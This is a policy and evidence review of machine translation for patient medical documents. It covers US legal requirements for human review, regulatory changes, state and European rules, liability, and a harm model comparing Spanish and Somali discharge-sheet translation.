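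Where there is no translation service to call, it may be cheaper to focus people's time where it matters most, as PROMPTS does by sending urgent messages to staff. Human translators can also prepare fixed answers to the most common questions in advance.

### Connections and control of data

Patients without internet do not always need an offline model, although poor internet access is the main argument for one. A text-message service can run a large model on a distant server, and the patient needs only a basic phone and a signal. However, one text message holds only 160 Latin characters, or 70 in Amharic script. Where there is no signal, a stored set of checked answers may be safer than a small model that writes new ones.

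Offline models also keep a patient's questions off a foreign company's servers. A ministry that depends on such a company has little control over prices or when a new version replaces the one it tested.

The people who supply the data may gain little from it. The Rwandan health workers received phones and travel costs but no pay for their time, although a Rwandan company, Digital Umuganda, built the recording and transcription tools. Licences can protect contributors but also limit use. The *AFRIDOC-MT* health texts are free only for non-commercial purposes, so a Nigerian startup would need permission to train a paid product on them.

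*Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that the charities Living Goods and CARE urged governments to fund data, standards and oversight before expanding AI for community health, at an event during the 2026 World Health Assembly. Participants said many projects remain pilots because data are poor and health systems cannot exchange records.

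## What does the law require when a medical text is machine-translated?

In the United States, a hospital may use software to translate a discharge sheet, but a qualified human translator must review the translation. This requirement comes from a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law. Section 1557 bans discrimination, including by national origin, in health programs that receive federal money. The Supreme Court and the federal government have interpreted national origin to include language, according to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*.

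Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that the rule covers virtually every organization in the health system, including hospitals, doctors' offices, nursing homes and insurers. It also protects companions, so a mother who reads only Somali has a right to language help even if her child, the patient, speaks English.

The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. Its main guidance is a letter dated December 5, 2024, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. The legal definition of limited English proficiency is broader than the Census one. It covers people who mainly use another language and have difficulty with English in any form, including reading. A patient who mainly uses another language may therefore have a right to help with paperwork even if they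 speak English easily.

### Three triggers for human review

Under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*), any one of three triggers is enough to require review. The table shows how they apply to the earlier discharge sentence about amoxicillin, the left leg and blood in the stool, and to a reminder that reads "Your appointment is on Tuesday, June 9, at 2 p.m."

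| Trigger | Discharge instruction | Appointment reminder |
|---|---|---|
| The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access | Yes. The patient cannot follow the treatment without it | Arguable. A patient who misses the visit misses care |
| Accuracy is essential | Yes. A lost "not" could injure the leg | Arguable. A wrong date defeats the purpose |
| The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language | Yes. It has a drug name, a dose and the word "stool" | No |

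Neither the rule nor the letter lists examples, so the last column is a judgment. A hospital can avoid the question by having a translator write the reminder once as a template and a program insert the date and time. A reminder that also tells the patient to stop a blood thinner five days before the visit clearly needs review. In a law firm's briefing, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, Nguyen (2026) expects many health care documents to meet at least one of the triggers.

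When HHS was writing the rule, a commenter asked it to require that a qualified translator check every machine translation. According to Nguyen, HHS declined. It also chose not to make hospitals tell patients when they had used translation software.

### Who can do the review

A qualified translator must have shown proficiency in writing and understanding both English and the other language. They must be able to translate accurately and impartially, without changes, omissions or additions, and must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The definition does not mention a certificate, so a bilingual nurse could qualify. But the HHS Office for Civil Rights warns in its letter that an employee's own claim to be proficient is not enough evidence.

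Automatic checks cannot replace this person, but post-editing by a qualified translator would meet the requirement.

The rule does not specify how closely the translator must read or whether the hospital must keep a record, so a hurried skim might count as a review. However, the rule also requires language help to be free, accurate and timely and to protect the patient's privacy, so a hospital cannot assume that a text complies just because someone reviewed it. When the civil rights office judges a hospital, it gives the most weight to how important the communication was. It also considers how well the hospital's written procedures for language help work, so hospitals have a practical reason to write down when staff may use translation software.

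### Rare languages, speech and other gaps

Hospitals must take "reasonable steps" to give each patient meaningful access, but they do not have to translate every document into every language. If a hospital cannot find anyone to review a machine-translated Somali discharge sheet, having an interpreter explain the English one aloud might be a reasonable step. Giving the family the unreviewed translation would not comply. The rule can therefore leave a family with nothing written in Somali.

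Speakers of rare languages may not learn that free language services exist. Discharge papers and consent forms must come with a notice about these services in English and at least the 15 languages most common among people with limited English in the state. A Tigrinya speaker in a state where Tigrinya ranks twentieth may get a notice they cannot read.

The review duty applies less clearly to speech. The civil rights office describes machine translation as text-based, while Youdelman and de Kervor include speech. The difference may not matter much in a consultation, because the rule separately requires the hospital to offer a qualified interpreter whenever it has to provide interpreting. The patient may decline the interpreter. The hospital also can't rely on the patient's teenage son, except temporarily in an emergency while it finds an interpreter.

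Another gap arises when a language model writes in Spanish directly from the patient's record, without an English draft. The review duty refers to an "underlying text" and "source documents", so a hospital might argue that the duty does not apply here. The duty to provide accurate language help probably still applies.

### Emergencies and warnings

The rule has no emergency exception for machine translation, but the December 2024 letter describes one. If a paramedic has to treat a patient urgently and no other language help is available, using an app may be reasonable while someone looks for an interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the translation "as soon as practicable".

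A routine discharge at four in the afternoon probably does not qualify, even if the hospital cannot reach a Somali translator until Monday. The office's example is urgent treatment, whereas a hospital knows that some patients will go home when translators are not working.

The office also wants patients to know that a machine-translated document may contain errors. In the letter, this advice applies only to texts that do not need human review, such as a simple reminder, though Nguyen presents it as general. A hospital cannot give a family an unreviewed discharge sheet and rely on a warning at the top.

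The letter is not binding. It explains how the office understood the rule under the previous administration. In January 2026, the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) withdrew earlier letters on abortion and foster care and guidance on COVID vaccines, but not the language letter. This suggests that the office still accepts the letter but does not prove it.

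### What changed in Washington

Since early 2025 the federal government has reduced its support for services in languages other than English. The table shows the main steps and their effect on hospitals.

| Date | Action | Applies to | Effect on the review duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Executive Order 14224 makes English the official language | Federal agencies | None |
| July 2025 | Justice Department memo encourages machine translation | Federal agencies | None |
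| October 2025 | A court strikes down the gender-identity parts of the 2024 rule | Everyone the rule covers | None |
| July 2026 | HHS ends disparate-impact liability under Title VI | Organizations that HHS funds | None directly, but enforcement may weaken |

Executive Order 14224 canceled a 2000 order that told agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to write guidance for the organizations they fund. The new order did not require any agency to stop translating. The National Health Law Program, which campaigns for language access, points out that an executive order cannot repeal a law such as the Affordable Care Act.

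Hospitals did lose some help. The Justice Department withdrew its guidance for organizations it funds (*Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients*, 2025). It also took down LEP.gov, a website of advice on language services. The December 2024 letter had recommended the site to hospitals for finding the 15 most common languages in their state.

On July 14, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it would lead an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services" (*Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump's Executive Order*). Its memo encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use" of AI and machine translation. According to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*, the memo did not mention human review, although the government's guide tells agencies to have a competent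 human translator check all translations.

A hospital cannot use this memo as permission to skip the review, because the memo is addressed to agencies. Some agencies cannot skip it either, such as the Indian Health Service, which runs hospitals and clinics for Native Americans. Section 1557 also covers that agency, so its staff still need a translator to check a machine-translated discharge sheet.

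Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. A practice has a **disparate impact** if it applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more than others. For example, a hospital that gives every patient instructions in English may not intend to discriminate, but it puts patients who cannot read English at a disadvantage.

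Until July 2026, HHS regulations under Title VI banned practices with discriminatory effects, even if the discrimination was unintentional. Patients could not sue on that basis because the Supreme Court had ruled out such suits in Alexander v. Sandoval in 2001, which left enforcement to the government, as the National Law Review explains. The Justice Department removed the ban from its own regulations in December 2025, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), and HHS did the same seven months later.

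HHS announced on July 23, 2026 that it would still act against intentional discrimination based on national origin and would consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit elder-care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But people with disparate-impact claims now effectively have no remedy under that law.

### Does the review duty still stand?

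The duty to review machine translations, set out in Section 92.201, almost certainly still applies. In June 2026, HHS published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) listing the provisions that the court had struck down in Tennessee v. Kennedy. Section 92.201 is not among them, and HHS confirmed that the rest of the 2024 rule remains in force. HHS also promised to continue enforcing the rule's protections against national-origin discrimination. The online edition of the regulations still contained the duty on July 20. The Title VI rule came three days later but did not change the Section 1557 regulations, and no later change seems to have appeared by early December.

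The duty to review translations may now be easier to challenge. In Tennessee v. Kennedy, the court ruled that HHS had interpreted Title IX, the sex discrimination law that Section 1557 builds on, too broadly. For national origin, Section 1557 builds on Title VI. A hospital facing a penalty could argue that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination and so cannot support the duty. The government could reply that a hospital acts intentionally if it knows that a patient can't read English and does nothing. It is uncertain whether the current administration would make that argument, or which side would win.

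HHS could also repeal the duty. The National Health Law Program is somewhat reassured that regulations normally change only after public notice and comment. But according to LeadingAge, HHS issued its July 2026 rule without either, and the rule took effect immediately. If HHS tried to repeal the Section 1557 duty the same way, opponents would probably sue, but hospitals might have little warning.

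### California and Texas

Some states require hospitals to tell patients when they use AI. Nguyen explains that California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI-generated communications that no human has reviewed, but does not require human review. The law applies to messages about a patient's health and excludes administrative ones, such as appointment reminders.

AB 3030 also differs from the federal rule on whose review counts. It waives the disclaimer only if a licensed or certified health care provider has read the message. A translator usually isn't one, so a Somali sheet that a translator has corrected may still need the disclaimer. A doctor who cannot read Somali is a health care provider but cannot check the text. The safest course for a California hospital is to have a translator review the sheet and to include the disclaimer in both Somali and English.

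The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act requires providers to disclose their use of AI in relation to a health care service or treatment. That wording seems broad enough to cover the translation of discharge instructions, and it may apply even if a translator has reviewed them. The federal review duty also applies in both states, so disclosure alone is not enough.

Another California bill, AB 1242, would have gone further. According to Nguyen, it would not have counted AI without human review as a "qualified translator" or "qualified interpreter", or its output as a "translation". But CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025) records that a Senate committee held the bill on August 13, 2026. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would need a new bill. AB 1242 mainly concerned state agencies, so it might not have affected private hospitals even if it had passed.

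### England and the European Union

England relies more on guidance. In 2018, NHS England advised the organizations that buy translation for general practices and other primary care to avoid automated online tools such as Google Translate, because nobody could assure the quality of the results. This advice is stricter than the US rule, which allows any tool if a qualified person reviews the result. But it is not a regulation that applies to every hospital, and it predates today's language models.

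The European Union regulates the software more than the translated text. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software intended by its manufacturer for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general translation tool normally has no such purpose. A product that translates a discharge sheet and also advises the patient on doses might count as a medical device, and its manufacturer would then have to show that it is safe.

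The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and a list of specific uses, which includes triage of emergency patients but not medical translation. The Act also requires developers to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system, which would cover a chatbot that answers a patient's questions but probably not a printed discharge sheet. The Act does not require a qualified translator to review a discharge sheet, although member states run their own health systems and can set stricter rules.

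### Who is liable for a harmful error?

Suppose a hospital gives a family a machine-translated sheet with the wrong dose, and the child is harmed. Under Section 1557, the hospital is responsible for language help even if it bought the translation from a company, because it must make sure its contractors are qualified. The civil rights office can investigate, and Youdelman and de Kervor write that patients can sue in certain circumstances. But a suit under Section 1557 may not bring much money, because the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress in Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller (2022).

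An injured patient is more likely to claim malpractice or negligence under state law. The patient would have to show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that the translation caused the injury. A hospital would struggle to argue that it had been careful if it had skipped a review required by federal law. Arranging the review would strengthen its defense, though a court might still find the reviewer negligent for missing an obvious error.

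Youdelman and de Kervor mention a study, commissioned by the National Health Law Program, that identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases linked to missing language services. In Rajatheepan v Barking, Havering and Redbridge NHS Foundation Trust (2018), the English High Court held a hospital trust liable for a baby's brain damage because staff had not made sure that the mother, a Tamil speaker with little English, understood how to feed him. The case did not involve software, but the same reasoning could apply to a machine-translated sheet that a mother cannot understand.

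There is no settled rule for how the hospital, the doctor, the reviewer and the software company would share the cost of a harmful machine translation, and Nguyen cites no court decision on one. Software companies usually limit their liability in their contracts, so a hospital may be unable to recover what it pays a family.

A new EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For software sold from December 9, 2026, people injured by a defect can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. They still have to prove the defect, and courts have yet to decide whether one wrong sentence from a usually accurate translation tool would count as one.

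## When is machine translation safe enough to use?

A machine translation is safe enough if giving it to the patient is likely to do less harm than anything else the hospital can offer. That depends on how much harm an error could do, how well the software has performed in that language and type of text, and whether a qualified person can review the result. It also depends on how long the patient would wait for something better, and what they would have in the meantime.

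### The document, the language and the reviewer

Guidance often starts with the type of document. Haynes (2026) interviewed California hospitals, clinics, officials and software companies for *AI and Language Access in Health Care* and proposed three tiers of risk. The table gives some of her examples.

| Who does the work | Examples |
|---|---|
| A person | Consent for surgery, end-of-life discussions, a new cancer diagnosis |
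| Software, with human review | Discharge instructions for complex conditions, how to prepare for a colonoscopy |
| Software alone | Appointment reminders, flu clinic announcements, portal messages about nonurgent issues |

Even in the last tier, Haynes still expects a person to check a template once before software reuses it. Portal messages don't fit this tier because nobody can check them in advance, and even a nonurgent message can change a dose ("Your potassium is a little low, so take two tablets instead of one").

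The tiers also don't account for which language is involved. Brewster and colleagues would allow unreviewed translation for tasks such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages where the software meets strict standards. A hospital therefore needs to consider the document and the language together.

Hospitals also differ in how easily they can find a reviewer. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where about 70% of patients speak Spanish, staff used to spend up to two hours translating one patient's discharge papers. According to Haynes, they now correct a machine draft in 5 to 10 minutes, so the hospital has little reason to skip the review. Contra Costa Health, a California county system, has 11 staff interpreters for more than a dozen languages. Some of its emergency and maternity patients have spoken languages that even its outside phone service could not cover.

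Price matters less than time for a single instruction sheet. Haynes reports that professional translation costs 10 to 30 cents a word, so a typical 243-word sheet would cost about $24 to $73.

### A Spanish and a Somali discharge sheet

Suppose a child is leaving the hospital, and the parents read only Spanish or only Somali. The hospital could give them only the English discharge sheet, a machine translation immediately, a machine translation immediately and a corrected version the next day, or a professional translation after three days. US law rules out unreviewed machine translation for most discharge sheets, but it is still worth asking which option would do the least harm.

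The error rates come from Martos and colleagues. Of 148 sections, 10 machine-translated and 10 professionally translated ones contained a clinically impactful error in Spanish, and 136 and 19 did in Somali. The other inputs are assumptions:

- The instructions matter for ten days, and equally on each day.
- A section that the family cannot read for all ten days costs 1 point. A correct section costs nothing.
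- A section with a clinically impactful error costs k points over the ten days.
- A reviewed machine translation is as accurate as a professional one, which roughly fits Brewster and colleagues' results.
- The family switches to the better version as soon as it arrives.

If t is the share of the ten days that passes before the final version arrives, then:

Harm per 100 sections = 100 × [t × (cost per section before) + (1 − t) × (cost per section after)]

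For example, suppose the Somali machine translation is reviewed after one day and k is 3. Before the review, 91.9% of sections are faulty, so the average harm is 2.76. Afterward, 12.8% are faulty and the average harm is 0.385. The total harm is 100 × (0.1 × 2.76 + 0.9 × 0.385), or about 62. The table shows all the results, and lower numbers are better.

| Option | Spanish, k = 0.5 | Spanish, k = 3 | Somali, k = 0.5 | Somali, k = 3 |
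|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machine translation now | 3 | 20 | 46 | 276 |
| Machine translation now, review after one day | 3 | 20 | 10 | 62 |
| Professional translation after three days | 32 | 44 | 34 | 57 |

In Spanish, an immediate machine translation is better than waiting or providing only the English sheet, whether a faulty section does half as much harm as an unreadable one or three times as much. Review adds nothing because the two error rates are equal. In Somali, the answer depends on how harmful a faulty section is. If it does half as much harm as an unreadable one, the family should get the machine translation now and the correction tomorrow. If it does three times as much, the unreviewed translation is much worse than the English sheet, and waiting for a professional translation is slightly better than sending the machine translation now and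 correcting it tomorrow.

### Which assumption changes the answer?

The most important assumption is k, the harm a faulty section does relative to an unreadable one, and no published study seems to have measured it. A faulty section still helps the family somewhat if k is below 1, but misleads them enough to leave them worse off than an unreadable section would if k is above 1.

Machine translation is better than untranslated English only when the share of faulty sections multiplied by k is less than 1. With the Seattle error rates, that holds for k below about 15 in Spanish, 2.5 in Vietnamese, 1.9 in Chinese and 1.1 in Somali.

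Current practice sets a rough upper limit on k. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 20% of professionally translated Chinese sections. If those translations do more good than harm, k must be below about 5 for the errors professionals make, though machine errors may be worse on average.

The value of k also varies from line to line. A parent who reads "Call us if you see blood on your chair" will probably be puzzled, which is about as bad as having no instruction, but one who reads "Put weight on your left leg" may do it. A hospital should assume a high k for any sheet with even one line where a mistake could cause serious injury, such as the dose of a blood thinner.

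For the Somali sheet with k at 3, the two best options are close (57 and 62), so the choice between them can depend on other assumptions, such as the speed of the review. If the reviewer also takes three days, the score for machine translation with later review rises from 62 to 110, which is worse than English only. If the corrected sheet never reaches the family, the score rises to 276. A hospital that has no reliable way to contact a Somali-speaking family should not count on correcting the sheet later.

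The calculation also assumes that families get nothing from an English sheet, but some will translate it with a phone app. If the app is as inaccurate as the hospital's software, waiting becomes more harmful, and the next-day correction becomes the better choice once more than about one family in ten uses an app. In Tse and colleagues' interviews, 14 of 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers used such tools. If Somali-speaking families used them at the same rate, the score for waiting would rise from 57 to 94.

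The best option for Somali is to have a translator correct the machine draft before the family leaves, which lowers the score with k at 3 to 39. The hospital may not be able to offer this. Having an interpreter explain the English sheet aloud would also make waiting less harmful, but that option can't be scored because there are no published error rates for it.

The Spanish result is less certain if the calculation uses whole sheets instead of sections. Eight of the 34 machine-translated Spanish sheets contained a clinically impactful error, compared with four of the professional ones. At those rates, waiting three days for a professional translation is better than using an unreviewed machine translation if a sheet with an error does about twice as much harm as an unreadable one. That seems unlikely for most sheets, since the rest of the page is still useful, and the difference between eight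 and four may be due to chance. Still, the sheet-level result is a reason not to dismiss review in Spanish.

These rates are for a neural translation system, and newer language models may do better in Somali. If k is 3, the share of faulty sections would have to fall from 92% to below 33% for an unreviewed translation to be better than English only.

### Should human review stay mandatory?

The US rule that a qualified translator must review machine translations of critical texts has defenders and critics. Defenders point out that patients cannot detect the errors themselves. The American Translators Association's *ATA Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, which its board approved in May 2025, warns that AI translations may look accurate to people without language expertise. It accepts AI for predictable, low-risk content and for first drafts, but says the risk of mistranslation is unacceptable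 in fields such as health care.

The International Federation of Translators' *Position Paper of the FIT on the Use of AI in Interpreting* firmly opposes replacing people with unsupervised, unrevised machine interpreting and translation. Translators have a financial interest in this position and software companies have one in the opposite position, so the evidence matters more than either side's view.

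According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, HHS justified its post-editing requirement by reporting that every study it reviewed had found error rates too high for use in health settings. That is no longer a fair description of the research on Spanish, but it still fits the results for Somali.

Defenders also argue that unreviewed text creates a second-class service. An English-speaking family gets instructions from someone who can read them and take responsibility for them, while a Somali-speaking family would get a page that nobody at the hospital has understood. Briva-Iglesias (2026) warns that efficiency gains can hide errors and shift responsibility between clinicians, translators and health systems. One clinician told Haynes, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility," but a doctor who cannot read Somali cannot meet that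 responsibility.

Critics of the rule reply that the English-only page is already a second-class service. Elaine Khoong told the UCSF Action Research Center that fewer than three in ten outpatient settings can offer a professionally translated care plan. She still recommends professional translators where possible, but she thinks health care is approaching the point where refusing to use machine translation does more harm than using it for low-risk text.

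Anyaegbuna and colleagues write that mandatory review may unintentionally limit access for speakers of languages with few qualified translators. They suggest studying, before anyone changes the rule, whether performance-based criteria would strike a better balance.

Lopez and colleagues have a more detailed proposal, in which HHS would set acceptable error rates by language and say when machine translation can be used without review. The proposal for independent trials in underrepresented languages, which Slator summarizes, would let hospitals skip new baseline studies for well-tested combinations, such as GPT-4o in Spanish, and spend the money on continuous monitoring.

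The critics' best point is that review does not guarantee safety. Martos and colleagues found a clinically impactful error in 11 of 34 professionally translated Somali sheets. A standard based on results would at least require someone to measure the accuracy of the translations patients receive, whether a person or a machine produced them.

The defenders' best reply is that a performance standard would do little for the people the critics most want to help, because translation software tends to be worst in the languages with the fewest translators. If the software fails to meet the standard in Somali, the hospital still can't use it alone, and a Somali-speaking family is no better off. If the hospital drops both the review and the standard, the patients with the worst translations will have the least protection.

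Testing also takes up scarce reviewers' time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sheets contain a dangerous error, a hospital needs about 300 sheets in a row without one. If checking a short Somali sheet takes about four minutes, as correcting one did in Brewster and colleagues' study, the test would take about 20 hours. With the same 20 hours, a hospital that sends home 40 Somali-speaking families a year could review every sheet for more than seven years. It would also have to repeat the test when the model changed. Performance standards therefore make sense when a language has many patients or when one organization runs the test for every hospital.

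On the current evidence, hospitals could reasonably rely on a performance standard instead of human review for simple, low-risk Spanish text. The case for doing this with Somali is much weaker. Hospitals would help Somali speakers more by making reviewers easier to reach, for example by sharing translators with other hospitals and giving those translators machine drafts to correct. Asian Health Services, a clinic network in Oakland that serves patients in 14 languages, has qualified multilingual staff review machine translations alongside their other work, according to Haynes. The network's chief executive says the tools improved a lot within a year but still need oversight.

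Neither side has a good answer for a patient when no translator is available and machine translation has not been tested in the patient's language. The hospital would have to guess both the error rate and k. Judging by the Somali figures, a full page of unreviewed medical instructions could easily do more harm than good.

### Conditions for use

The table lists conditions a hospital could set before using machine translation, and what supports each one. Most of these conditions apply even when a translator reviews every text.

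| Condition | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Test each language on the hospital's own texts | Strong evidence that accuracy varies by language and text |
| Set limits by document type | Some evidence on risk, but judgment on where to draw the line |
| Write the English plainly | Moderate evidence |
| Warn the patient in their own language | Judgment |
| Keep the English original alongside | Judgment |
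| Give the patient a way to reach an interpreter | Indirect evidence |
| Protect the patient's privacy | Mainly law |
| Record translations and report errors | Judgment |
| Retest after the model changes | Mostly judgment |

The strongest case is for testing each language separately. In Taira and colleagues' study, volunteers found 94% of Google Translate's Spanish instructions accurate but only 55% of its Armenian ones, though both languages are common in the community studied. Lopez and colleagues suggest that hospitals first test on past documents, so that no patient is at risk, and then run a short pilot, perhaps two weeks, with a single language or document type.

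They also describe a simple test of understanding. A clinician turns five important points from a discharge summary into open questions, which a patient representative answers after reading only the translation. The test would show whether a reader can find the dose and the warning signs, which an average rating may not show.

A supplier's own results are not a substitute for independent evaluation. In Los Angeles, more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries were rated "medically acceptable", but the software company ran that evaluation, using feedback from the hospital's interpreters. Hospitals should ask for results broken down by language and document type. California officials told Haynes that they trust such results more than a single accuracy figure.

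Limits on machine translation for each type of document should depend on the line where an error would do the most harm. Nigatu and colleagues found more life-threatening errors in translated discharge summaries than in general health information, which supports treating the two differently. But no experiment shows exactly which documents are safe to machine translate. Consent forms clearly need a human translator, while a reminder with only a date and time can come from a checked template.

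The evidence is fairly consistent that plain English is safer to translate. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, the sentence "Stop smoking" got full marks on every scale in Spanish and Chinese, while harder sentences scored lower. Wu and colleagues' translators considered text harmful when software mistranslated an acronym or left it unexplained. Doctors can therefore reduce the risk by spelling out abbreviations and putting one instruction in each sentence. Having a language model make these changes is less certain to help, because in Nigatu and colleagues' test it reduced errors overall but introduced some new ones.

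After their 2019 study of Google Translate in Spanish and Chinese, Khoong and colleagues advised hospitals to use machine translations to supplement the English instructions, not replace them, and to warn of possible errors. Keeping the English lets a pharmacist, another doctor or a bilingual relative check a line that looks wrong. Printing each English sentence next to its translation would make this easier.

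A human translator can write the warning about machine translation once per language, so that at least the warning is correct. No published study seems to have tested whether such a warning changes what patients do, and it could make a parent distrust a correct dose. The warning should therefore tell readers what to do if they doubt a line, such as calling a number where staff can add an interpreter. Professional interpreters improve understanding, but nobody seems to have tested them as a backup for machine-translated text.

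Privacy depends mostly on which version of a product the staff use. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles patient information on its behalf. Haynes reports that Google does not sign one for its free Google Translate website, so staff should not paste a discharge sheet into it. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services can comply with HIPAA if the hospital has the contract and sets them up properly.

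Lopez and colleagues want hospitals to keep a record of every translation, including the model, the language, the first draft, the final text, the reviewer, the editing time and any harmful errors. If a translator later discovers that the software confuses two medicines, the hospital can find the families who received translations with that error. Haynes also wants California's Medicaid contracts to require reports on health plans' use of AI translation, including how much they use, in which languages, and any incidents.

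Patients who cannot read the English have nothing to compare the translation with, so they will not report most errors. Hospitals therefore also need translators to rate a sample regularly, and Lopez and colleagues suggest about once a month. They also suggest that the software occasionally ask reviewers why they left a sentence unchanged, to stop them from approving drafts automatically. That idea is plausible but seems untested in medical translation.

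Hospitals should retest translation software because both the software and the texts change. Martos and colleagues warn that quality can decline as a hospital's documents become less like the ones the model was trained on. Lopez and colleagues recommend new tests after significant changes to the model or the workflow. A public chatbot may change without notice, so a hospital should use a service that lets it choose a fixed version and decide when to update. It should also decide in advance which test results would make it stop using the software for a language, since that decision is harder to make once staff depend on the software.
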